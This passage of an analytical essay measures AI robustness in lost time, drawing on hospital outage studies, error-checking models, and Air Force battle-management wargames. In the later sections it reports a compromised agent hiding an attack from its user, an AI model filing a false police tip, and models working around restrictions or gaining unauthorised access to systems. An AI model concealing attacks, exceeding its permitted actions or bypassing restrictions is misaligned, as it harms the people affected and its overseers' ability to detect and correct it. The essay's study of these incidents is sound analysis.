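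Motala's patients lost almost no time, but the share of staff ratings showing a high workload nearly doubled. Staff seem to have made up for the disruption by working harder. A test that measured only how long patients stayed would have missed this increase in workload.

Some delays last far longer than the failure that caused them. *Measuring the effects of computer downtime on hospital pathology processes* (Wang, Coiera and colleagues, 2016) matched tests caught up in five short failures with similar tests from unaffected periods. In one failure, clinicians couldn't log in to see results for 17 minutes. They took 10.3 days to read the affected potassium results, compared with 2.0 days for the matched ones. Clinicians who couldn't open a result when they wanted it may not have come back to it until much later. The study had too few affected tests to examine results that nobody read at all,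 so the exact size of the delay is uncertain. Another failure had no effect on how quickly the laboratory processed troponin, a test for heart damage.

### Delays at neighbouring hospitals

When a hospital turns ambulances away, other hospitals have to take the patients. On May 1, 2021, ransomware hit a group of four hospitals in San Diego County that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments whose own computers were working normally. They compared the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks of disruption and the four weeks after the attacked hospitals restored their systems.

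| Measure at the two neighbours | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Median stay of patients admitted to hospital | 614 min | 822 min | 680 min |
| Patients who left before seeing a clinician | 2.6% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Median time to a scan for suspected stroke | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |

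Ambulance arrivals rose by 35% during the attack, while total visits rose by 15%. Patients who needed admission already had by far the longest stays, and their stays lengthened the most. In the four weeks after the restoration, the neighbouring hospitals still had longer stays than before the attack, and more of their patients left without seeing a clinician.

Patients with suspected strokes did not wait longer for a scan, although the departments raised 103 stroke alerts during the attack, up from 59. Staff evidently protected the most urgent cases. The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase in visits may have had other causes, such as people returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased.

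A much larger study, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, looked for effects on survival. An early manuscript used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, to study 74 ransomware attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. In one version of its analysis, the published paper, *Hacked to Pieces?*, compares hospitals under attack with those attacked at least five weeks later. This helps because attacked hospitals tend to be larger and busier than others.

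According to the published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%. That is a very large effect for a disruption of a few weeks, but its exact size is uncertain. The main estimate in the early manuscript was a rise of 20.7%, or 0.77 percentage points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the manuscript found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. McGlave and colleagues also found that neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients without an increase in deaths among their own inpatients.

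A delay that is harmless for one patient can be fatal for another. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies from around the world and identified two groups at particular risk: patients for whom minutes or hours are decisive, such as those with strokes or major injuries, and patients who depend on digital systems and can decline quickly without them, including people with cancer or diabetes. The review collects reports of harm, so it can't show how often each kind occurs. It suggests that an operator should count delays separately for its most urgent cases, because an average across all cases would hide them.

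### Why manual work may be worse than before the AI

How well staff worked before the AI arrived is a poor guide to how well they can work without it now if they have since lost practice or changed the way they work. At the hospital Larsen and colleagues studied, nurses had no formal training in working without the record system. They relied on senior colleagues who remembered the days before it, and those colleagues then had too much to do. Some staff knew only half of a fallback procedure and improvised the rest.

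The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared examinations done without AI before the introduction with those done without AI afterwards, when doctors were regularly using it for other patients. The measure was the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

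The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to a summary by HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large. There was still a drop after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that the rate fell at every centre, by widely varying amounts, and that the comparison covered 795 examinations before and 648 after.

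Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have found fewer growths even if they had never used AI. Because the study compares two periods, the patients may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. A few months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. Doctors may instead have become less watchful because they were used to the software prompting them.

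An operator planning a fallback would need to know which explanation is right, because regular practice without AI would help with lost skill, while heavy workload calls for more staff. Whichever is right, detection without AI was lower than before, so the old detection rate would have overestimated fallback performance. Measuring time would also not reveal the loss, since an examination that misses a growth takes no longer than one that finds it.

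Experiments on automation in general suggest the same. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that varied how much of a task a machine did. With more automation, people performed better and generally had less work while the machine functioned. When it failed, they performed worse and understood the situation less well than people who had less automation. This harm was most likely when the machine went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

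The agent at the 80-case desk is well past that point, because it settles most cases itself. An assistant that only gathered the documents for each claim would save less time on a normal day but would probably leave staff better prepared to take over. The experiments mostly tested people at the moment of failure, after brief practice with a simulated task, so they provide little evidence about experienced staff several hours into an outage, who may have recovered some of their old speed.

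### Outages of shared software and AI services

Many organisations can lose the same service at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world by sending out a faulty update. Technicians had to repair the affected machines one by one, because they couldn't apply the fix over the internet.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a system that was already checking every few hours whether hospitals' internet-facing services responded. The system detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. In one set of checks, 58.1% of the affected services recovered within six hours, while 7.8% were down for more than 48. At least a fifth of all the disrupted services detected had a direct role in patient care, such as viewing medical images or monitoring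 unborn babies.

This method works during an outage and doesn't depend on overworked staff keeping paper records. But it measures only the time until a service responds again, not how well a hospital managed with a fallback in the meantime or how long its staff then took to catch up.

Research on outages of AI services has the same gap. In 2025, Xiaoyu Chu and colleagues analysed outages at eight language-model services from three providers. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. These statistics help customers choose a provider but don't measure how much an hour-long outage delays users' work.

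Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with fresh news. Investors were evidently using the chatbot to interpret that news, though the fall doesn't show whether they lost money by trading less.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, using the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Experienced programmers in Italy became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. An operator therefore can't count every hour without AI as lost work. But programmers now delegate far more to AI than they did in 2023, so a similar ban today would probably be much more disruptive.

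None of these studies measured a backlog. An operator can measure one by logging when each case arrives and when someone finishes it, including cases that staff complete on paper.

### Impact tolerances

UK financial regulators require banks and insurers to set an "impact tolerance", a limit on disruption, for each important service, such as making payments. Firms must also map the people, systems and suppliers behind each service, including any AI systems, and show that they could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Firms have had to meet these limits since the transition period ended in 2025.

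Suppose the desk's tolerance is a two-hour delay for any case. A four-hour outage stays just within this limit if staff start working by hand at once. If they spend the first hour noticing the failure and organising the switch, the worst-affected case is two and a half hours late, which breaches the tolerance even though the agent was down for the same four hours.

Shelby argues that limits on the length of outages are not enough for AI, because a model can get worse without going down. In Shelby's example, a lender moves into a new customer segment and its credit model makes increasingly poor decisions about the new applicants. Every decision arrives on time, so the lender never breaches a tolerance that counts only hours of downtime. Shelby proposes that impact tolerances should also cover correctness. Firms would decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it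 as failed, check it regularly against cases with known answers, and switch to the fallback when it exceeds that limit.

The proposal fills a gap, but a correctness threshold needs to account for the delay that switching to manual work causes. Suppose a faulty update raises the desk's error rate from 2% to 7%, and staff working by hand would keep it at 2%. Over four hours, switching would prevent 16 errors and cause 960 case-hours of delay, or 60 case-hours per error prevented. That delay is worth accepting if a wrong decision denies somebody an urgent payment, but not if a clerk can correct it the next day.

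Firms would also have to detect the decline reliably. If the desk checks 50 cases a day, a 2% error rate means one error a day on average, and a 5% rate means two and a half. Chance could easily hide that difference on any given day. Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is harder still when a firm uses an outside provider's model, which may change without notice.

Whether a firm can stay within its tolerance depends on what could replace the AI. Shelby divides AI systems into those a firm could swap for another model, those it could replace with a slower process such as manual work, and those with no workable alternative. A system can move into the last group without anyone deciding this. For example, a firm may introduce a customer-service assistant and keep a call centre as a backup, then gradually cut the call centre because it seems idle. At the 80-case desk, cutting the number of cases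 staff can clear by hand from 40 an hour to 20 would double the total delay caused by a four-hour outage, to 1,920 case-hours. On a normal day, the firm would see only the savings from the cut, as long as enough reviewers remained to handle referrals.

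## Errors that nobody notices cost no time at first

The main objection to scoring robustness by time is that a firm that cuts back on checking, like one that runs down its call centre, sees only the savings at first. If an attacker tricks the agent on the 80-case desk into paying an invoice to the wrong account, the case takes the usual 36 seconds and no reviewer sees it. Shaw treats concealment as part of the attacker's objective, because an attack is weaker if the user notices it at once. In Shaw's tests, the compromised agent concealed the attack by telling its user only that it had completed the task.

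A team can also look faster because it has stopped checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use an AI model to draft a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts. The brief takes 90 minutes by hand. One analyst compares the draft with the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skims the draft and sends it after six minutes. The second analyst finishes 28 minutes sooner, but the two wrong figures are now in use and somebody will have to deal with them later.

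The objection rules out any score that stops timing when a case closes. A score that also counts time lost to errors later can still work, but only if somebody finds the errors and decides how much lost time to attribute to each.

### Weaker evidence means more time or more mistakes

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out the trade-off between speed and accuracy in decisions based on uncertain evidence. In his method, sequential testing, the decision-maker looks at one piece of evidence at a time, keeps a running total of how strongly the evidence favours one answer over the other, and stops when the total reaches a limit set in advance. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs less evidence on average, if the pieces of evidence are independent and equally informative.

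For example, a reviewer might have to decide whether an invoice is genuine. Each document the reviewer opens points to the right answer with probability p, and the reviewer stops when one answer is ahead by k documents. Then:

share of wrong decisions = 1 ÷ [1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))^k]

average documents read = k × (1 − 2 × share of wrong decisions) ÷ (2p − 1)

| Chance that a document points the right way | Lead required | Average documents read | Wrong decisions |
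|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 70% | 5 | 12.1 | 1.4% |
| 70% | 3 | 6.4 | 7.3% |
| 70% | 2 | 3.4 | 15.5% |
| 20% | 3 | 4.8 | 98.5% |

Suppose a fault reduces how often each document points the right way from 80% to 70%. To keep errors at about 1.5%, the reviewer has to read two and a half times as many documents. A reviewer who instead stops when one side leads by two documents will finish sooner than before the fault, but make ten times as many wrong decisions.

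The last row represents forgery. An attacker controls most of the documents, and each one points to the wrong answer 80% of the time. Random noise slows a careful reviewer down, but with this consistent deception the reviewer reads as many documents as before the fault and is nearly always wrong.

### The break-even cost of an error

Lijo combines time and errors in one calculation by comparing work done with an AI tool to the same kind of work done without it. The measured time ends when the worker hands over the result. An auditor who doesn't know which results involved AI then looks for errors in both groups.

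time saved = 1 − (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI)

extra escaped errors = share of results with an error, with AI − the same share without AI

(The first formula compares total hours, which is only one of several averages in use.) The choice is easy if the tool is faster and lets through no more errors. If it is faster but lets through more, somebody has to weigh an error against a minute. Lijo declines to set a standard price, because a wrong figure in a board memo matters more than a wrong colour on a slide. Instead, the paper calculates the price at which the decision changes:

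break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with (18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes).

Lijo applies the formula to an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. By the formula, GPT-4 saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which is about nine minutes longer than the whole task took without AI.

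The formula also applies to a defence that slows people down. A check that adds three minutes to every case and prevents one error per hundred cases is worth having if an error wastes more than 300 minutes.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Lijo's second step is a model of how long a sensible worker would check an AI draft. The draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the worker takes κ minutes to find it on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). With κ at five minutes, five minutes of checking find 63% of errors and ten minutes find 86%. An error that the worker finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes later. The time that depends on checking is therefore:

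expected minutes = V + q × (chance of finding the error × R + chance of missing it × c)

One more minute of checking costs a minute and saves q × (c − R) ÷ κ × e^(−V/κ) minutes on average. The saving shrinks as V grows, because the worker has probably found the error already. The best time to stop is when the saving has fallen to one minute, which gives:

best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = κ ÷ (c − R)

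If the AI's error rate is below q₀, checking takes more time than it saves. Lijo uses 5 minutes for a check, 10 minutes for a repair and 600 minutes lost to each error that escapes, so q₀ is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

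As the AI improves from 30% errors to 1%, the worker saves 17 minutes of checking per draft, but the finished work contains as many errors as before (last column). Quality improves only once the AI is good enough to use unchecked. To be 95% confident that it is good enough in this example, somebody would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

If errors become harder to find, checking takes longer and still misses more of them. With κ at ten minutes instead of five, the best checking time at a 10% error rate rises from 12.3 minutes to nearly 18, and twice as many errors go undetected. An attacker who can't make an agent err more often could still do damage by making its errors look more plausible.

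### Over-trust is faster and worse

Suppose the worker believes that the AI errs ten times less often than it does, and the true error rate is above 8.5%. The worker then checks for 11.5 fewer minutes and also spends less time on repairs, because fewer errors come to light. The clock shows a saving of about 12 minutes per draft. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error instead of 0.85%. At 600 minutes each, the additional errors cost 45.8 minutes per draft, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes. For a worker who over-trusts the AI by a factor of m, and still does some checking, the general formula is:

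net loss in minutes = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

The formula also covers too little trust, where m is less than one. A worker who believes the AI errs ten times more often than it does loses only seven minutes per draft, all of it in extra checking. Excess caution wastes less time here than excess trust, though it looks worse in recorded working time.

An attack or a faulty update can produce the same loss without changing anyone's opinion of the AI. In the same model, suppose the error rate rises from 1% to 10% and nobody tells the people who check the drafts, so they keep checking each one for 0.8 minutes. The few extra repairs add about eight seconds to their time per draft, while the errors they miss add 45.8 minutes per draft to somebody's future workload.

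These figures assume that a draft has at most one error that matters, a repaired draft is sound, there are no false alarms, and the chance of finding an error follows the curve above. They also assume that the worker sets a checking time in advance, sticks to it, and chooses it to minimize total minutes, including those other people will spend later. The logarithmic rule did not hold when Lijo tried other search curves, but for any curve, over-trust never lengthens the work or reduces the number of escaped errors.

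The assumption about other people's minutes is probably the least realistic. If a manager counts only closed cases, a reviewer has little reason to care about ten hours of work in another department. A reviewer who treats an escaped error as 60 minutes instead of 600 has a q₀ of 10%, so would not check at all when one draft in ten is wrong. The model also assumes that a worker's skill at finding errors is fixed, although Wolfe's volunteers missed far more targets when targets were rare.

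### Tests with an AI reviewer and with people

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked one-page briefs with nine figures each. Some briefs contained one deliberately wrong figure. The reviewer had a tool that showed one line of a company's published accounts at a time. The reviewer's instructions set the time lost at three minutes per lookup and ten hours per missed error, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

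In the main comparison, 30% of drafts had an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figures got through in 40 briefs. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief but added 135 minutes later.

The reviewer had been told, falsely, that the drafter's error rate was 3%. That is below the 4.5% threshold, so skipping the check was the right choice given what it had been told. The reviewer could still recognise errors, and it corrected the wrong figure every time it called up a line that exposed one. In a further 40 briefs, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing.

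The model predicts that checking should increase gradually with the error rate, but in 96% of the reviews in a separate test, the reviewer looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them. The experiment was also small, with one reviewer model and planted errors. It doesn't directly show how people would behave, since they usually aren't told the penalty for each mistake.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The paper compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task three years earlier. In the easier rounds with advice from an AI system, the public switched to a wrong answer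 on that advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, including trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

So people do follow bad advice from AI, and training may reduce how often they do, although the two groups also differed in other ways. Both groups also kept their first answer about 45% of the time when the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion but acknowledge that it may partly reflect people's confidence in their own judgement. The study did not measure whether people who trusted the AI worked faster, so Lijo's main prediction remains untested on humans.

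A system's record of accuracy may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An attacker who waits until staff have learned to rely on a system would face less scrutiny.

### An attack that costs three times what the clock shows

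A hypothetical attack adds six minutes of staff time to each case and lets through two extra errors per hundred cases. If each error later costs 600 minutes, the total is:

6 + (0.02 × 600) = 18 minutes per case

The measured time includes six of those minutes. Whoever has to deal with the errors spends the other twelve, perhaps months later and in another organisation.

Ranking attacks by visible delay can therefore put them in the wrong order. A second attack might add ten minutes per case and no errors. Its visible delay is longer than the first attack's, but the total time lost is eight minutes less. The first attack is worse whenever an error leads to more than 200 minutes of lost time.

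The sum assumes that the team has time to spare. On the 80-case desk, six more minutes on each referral would cut the reviewers' capacity from 20 cases an hour to about 13. With 15 referrals arriving an hour, the queue would grow all day, and the visible part of the cost would be much larger than six minutes.

### Time to detection

How much time an error later takes up depends heavily on how long it goes unnoticed. Time to detection runs from when an error occurs until somebody recognises it. It should be measured alongside latency and recovery time, because both can stay normal when an error occurs.

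On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

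The run itself went smoothly. The model found a task, completed it and moved on. The tip was marked as spam, so no detective spent time on it either. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7. By those dates, detection took 72 days and notification another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

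Anthropic could shorten the first period by monitoring its tests more closely, and the second by agreeing in advance who calls whom. Nearly all of the 81-day delay came before anyone knew there was a problem, which the total alone doesn't show.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case alongside others in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the tip, but mainly because of a spam filter. Anthropic lost time only after detection, when it had to notify the agencies involved and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Nobody had attacked the model, so an attack success rate would not have counted the incident either.

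On a desk that handles many cases, a repeated error does more damage the longer it lasts. Suppose a fault on the desk that handles 80 cases an hour causes staff to miss two extra errors per hundred cases, or 12.8 in an eight-hour day. Suppose also that each error takes an hour to correct on the day it happens, plus half an hour for every working day it has gone unnoticed, as payments clear and other decisions come to depend on it. If staff find the fault after one day, the errors take 16 hours to correct. If they find it after 20 days, the errors take 1,536 hours, 96 times as long, because there are more of them and most are older.

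Detection times are hard to average because errors that are still hidden don't have one yet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and in July disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came across a set of transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. An average calculated in July would have left out this case, which was already about six months old. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

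An operator should therefore publish how hard it searched for errors along with how long it took to detect them. Otherwise, the operator that searches least will report the fewest old errors and the shortest average detection time.

### Harms that minutes can't measure

Measuring an error in minutes makes sense when somebody can spend those minutes correcting it. A clerk can recover a misdirected payment or reissue a letter, but nobody can reverse a death or make strangers forget a leaked medical record. The Philadelphia police objected to the false tip because such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and an estimate of detectives' hours would leave out the harm a false lead might do to a family or to a person it wrongly implicated.

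The arithmetic can go badly wrong if it includes such harms. Over 10,000 tasks, the tool that saves 18 minutes per task saves 3,000 hours and lets through 300 extra errors. Suppose 299 of them take an hour each to correct and the last one kills somebody. The calculation still shows a net saving if the death is counted as less than 2,701 hours of staff time. Few people would think it fair to weigh a death this way, least of all the relatives, who neither received the saving nor agreed to the risk.

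There is a serious argument for putting a price on even these harms. Lijo's break-even cost is a version of a ratio that health economists use to decide which treatments to fund, and health services with limited budgets have to weigh lives against money. Slower work can also kill, as the deaths among patients already in hospital during ransomware attacks suggest. An operator that refuses to set a price still weighs these harms against money whenever it decides how much checking to pay for, and it may do so carelessly.

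But health services weigh some patients' lives against others', through a public process. A firm that weighs its own staff time against harm to outsiders has a much weaker claim to decide how many minutes that harm is worth. Averaging also makes errors interchangeable, when one irreversible error may matter more than thousands that a clerk can fix. It is better for the operator to count irreversible errors separately and set a limit on them first, then use minutes to choose among the options within that limit.

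The limit should apply to the whole process, including the people in it, because people can make errors that a test of the machine alone would miss. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

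Strict limits on irreversible errors are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that they occur in fewer than one case in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 cases without one. The desk that handles 80 cases an hour would take 47 eight-hour days to get through that many, and somebody would have to audit every case.

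## When lost time changes the outcome: tempo and the evidence from wargames

A late decision does harm when something changes before it arrives. For example, a claimant's rent falls due, a supplier sells its last stock to another buyer, or an enemy unit drives away. In war, an opponent tries to cause such changes, so military thinkers have studied lost time more closely than most people. The US armed forces have also begun to time their staff working with and without AI.

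### Boyd's cycle

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described conflict as a contest between decision cycles. Each side observes the situation, orients itself, decides and acts, and its action changes what both sides see next. Most writers call this cycle the OODA loop, after the initials of its four steps. Orienting means making sense of the observations using training, experience and expectations. Boyd considered it the most important step because it affects what people notice and which options occur to them.

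Suppose one side takes 30 minutes to get from observing to acting, and its opponent changes position every 20 minutes. The opponent always moves at least once before the first side acts on what it observed. If the first side needs only 10 minutes, it acts before the opponent's next move half the time. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* compares this to a race in which the faster side laps the slower one.

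A side can also gain tempo by slowing its opponent, and it can try to do this at several points in the opponent's AI system. False objects in a video feed interfere with observing. A flood of doubtful alerts makes orienting harder, and a queue for human approval delays the decision.

The main criticism of this way of thinking is that it can make speed an end in itself. A headquarters that acts before it understands the situation may complete the cycle very quickly and achieve nothing. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that deciding faster is not enough, and that the advantage goes to the side whose people and machines together adapt faster than the enemy. Pfaff also points out that nobody can check a plan in advance the way they could check whether a camera has spotted a tank. The outcome is an unreliable test too, because the best available plan may fail and a badly reasoned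 one may work. Time to decision may appeal partly because it is much easier to measure than adaptation or the quality of a plan.

Boyd's emphasis on orientation suggests that he would have agreed with much of this criticism. Time still matters, because adapting quickly also requires a short cycle. But if a degraded AI system sends a staff in the wrong direction, the clock should run until they have changed course, however quickly they issued their first order.

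### The shape of the deadline

The cost of a delay depends on how the opportunity ends. Suppose that an opportunity is equally likely to lapse in any minute, however long it has already lasted, and that it lasts τ minutes on average. The chance that it is still open after t minutes is:

chance of being in time = e^(−t/τ)

If opportunities last 30 minutes on average but vary in length, a team that responds in 10 minutes catches 72% of them, and a team that takes 25 minutes catches 43%. If every opportunity lasts exactly 30 minutes, both teams catch them all.

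| Response time | Caught if opportunities lapse at random after 30 minutes on average | Caught with a fixed 30-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72% | 100% |
| 25 minutes | 43% | 100% |
| 29 minutes | 38% | 100% |
| 31 minutes | 36% | 0% |
| 60 minutes | 14% | 0% |

An attack that slows a team from 10 minutes to 25 therefore makes it lose more than a quarter of all opportunities if they lapse at random, but none if the deadline is fixed. Slowing a team from 29 minutes to 31 would make it lose about two opportunities in a hundred if they lapse at random, and all of them if the deadline is fixed. The 80-case desk could face both kinds of opportunity. A discount for early payment of an invoice usually ends on a set date, while an offer of scarce stock ends whenever another buyer takes it.

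An average response time isn't enough to work out the loss. A team that takes five minutes half the time and 45 minutes the other half has the same 25-minute average as a team that always takes 25. The less consistent team catches more of the opportunities that lapse at random (53% compared with 43%), but only half of those with the fixed deadline.

The type of deadline also affects whether a team should give up accuracy for speed. Suppose that a ten-minute response is right 60% of the time and a 25-minute response 90% of the time. If opportunities lapse at random, the quick team responds correctly and in time to 43% of them and the careful team to 39%. The quick team does slightly better even though it is wrong far more often, ignoring any harm that wrong responses do. With the fixed deadline, the quick team gets 60% and the careful team 90%.

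When two sides race for the same thing, the deadline is the other side's response time. If both response times vary at random in the way described above, the chance of winning the race is:

chance of acting first = opponent's average time ÷ (own average time + opponent's average time)

Two sides that each take 20 minutes on average have an even chance of acting first. If degradation slows one of them to 30 minutes, its chance drops to 40%. If AI instead makes both sides twice as fast, each still has a 50% chance, so neither gains tempo.

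### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most detailed public figures on military decision time come from US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force held three in Las Vegas in 2025, each lasting about two weeks. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, worked through simulated combat without AI and then with software that companies and military programmers had written or adapted during the event. Each round covered one small part of the job.

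| Round | Task | Reported result without AI | Reported result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Work out which actions are possible against a unit or event | No times published | Decisions seven times as fast |
| DASH 2, July | Choose a weapon for a target | About 10 or 16 minutes, depending on the account | Recommendations in under 10 seconds |
| DASH 3, September | Plan a sequence of actions | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

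In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers worked with software from four companies and a military team. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports an initial analysis in which average decision time fell sevenfold with AI. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. An Air Force colonel described its errors as "on par with human error".

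The crews always did the run without AI first, and the second scenario was similar, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. If half of the crews had started with the AI, the Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the AI.

A ratio is also little help in predicting outcomes without the actual times. If a crew became seven times faster by going from 35 minutes to 5, it would catch 85% of the randomly lapsing opportunities in the earlier example instead of 31%. If it made the same sevenfold improvement by going from 70 seconds to 10, the share would rise only from 96% to 99%.

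### Fast options that somebody has to check

DASH 2 produced larger numbers that are harder to reconcile. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes the officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that recommendations came 16 times faster. One battle manager told the outlet that the process took about ten minutes without AI. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a Space Force general gave the times as 8 seconds with AI and 16 minutes without it, a 120-fold difference. The general also said that the machine produced ten options and the people three,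 which is about three times as many rather than 30. The officials were probably describing different tools, tasks or stages of the work.

Many of the options were unusable. The general said they "weren't necessarily completely viable" and gave the example of pairing a target with a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

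People have to check the machine's options for bad ones, which takes much longer than generating them. Suppose somebody needs five minutes to check an option, always recognises a bad one and then moves on to the next. If 70% of the options are valid, finding a good one takes 7.1 minutes on average. Adding the machine's eight seconds gives about 7.3 minutes, compared with 16 minutes by hand. The decision is about 2.2 times as fast, although the recommendation arrived 120 times as fast.

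More options don't necessarily help either. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody could read them all, so the value of the output depended on how the software ranked them. An attacker could reduce that value by changing the ranking, without making any option worse.

DASH 3 had the most favourable results. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that American, Canadian and British staff typically took 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%. The organisers monitored the output for hallucinations (false or irrelevant content) and saw none.

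Ohlund explained the weak human results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most of the staff had trained for air operations, but the problems included a drifting Navy ship and an unexplained electronic signal. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all its data beforehand. A staff planning a familiar mission on its own network would probably do better than 48%, and a tool given untidy data might do worse than 97%.

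DASH 3 also left the weather problem from the previous round largely untested. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added effects such as closed airfields by hand.

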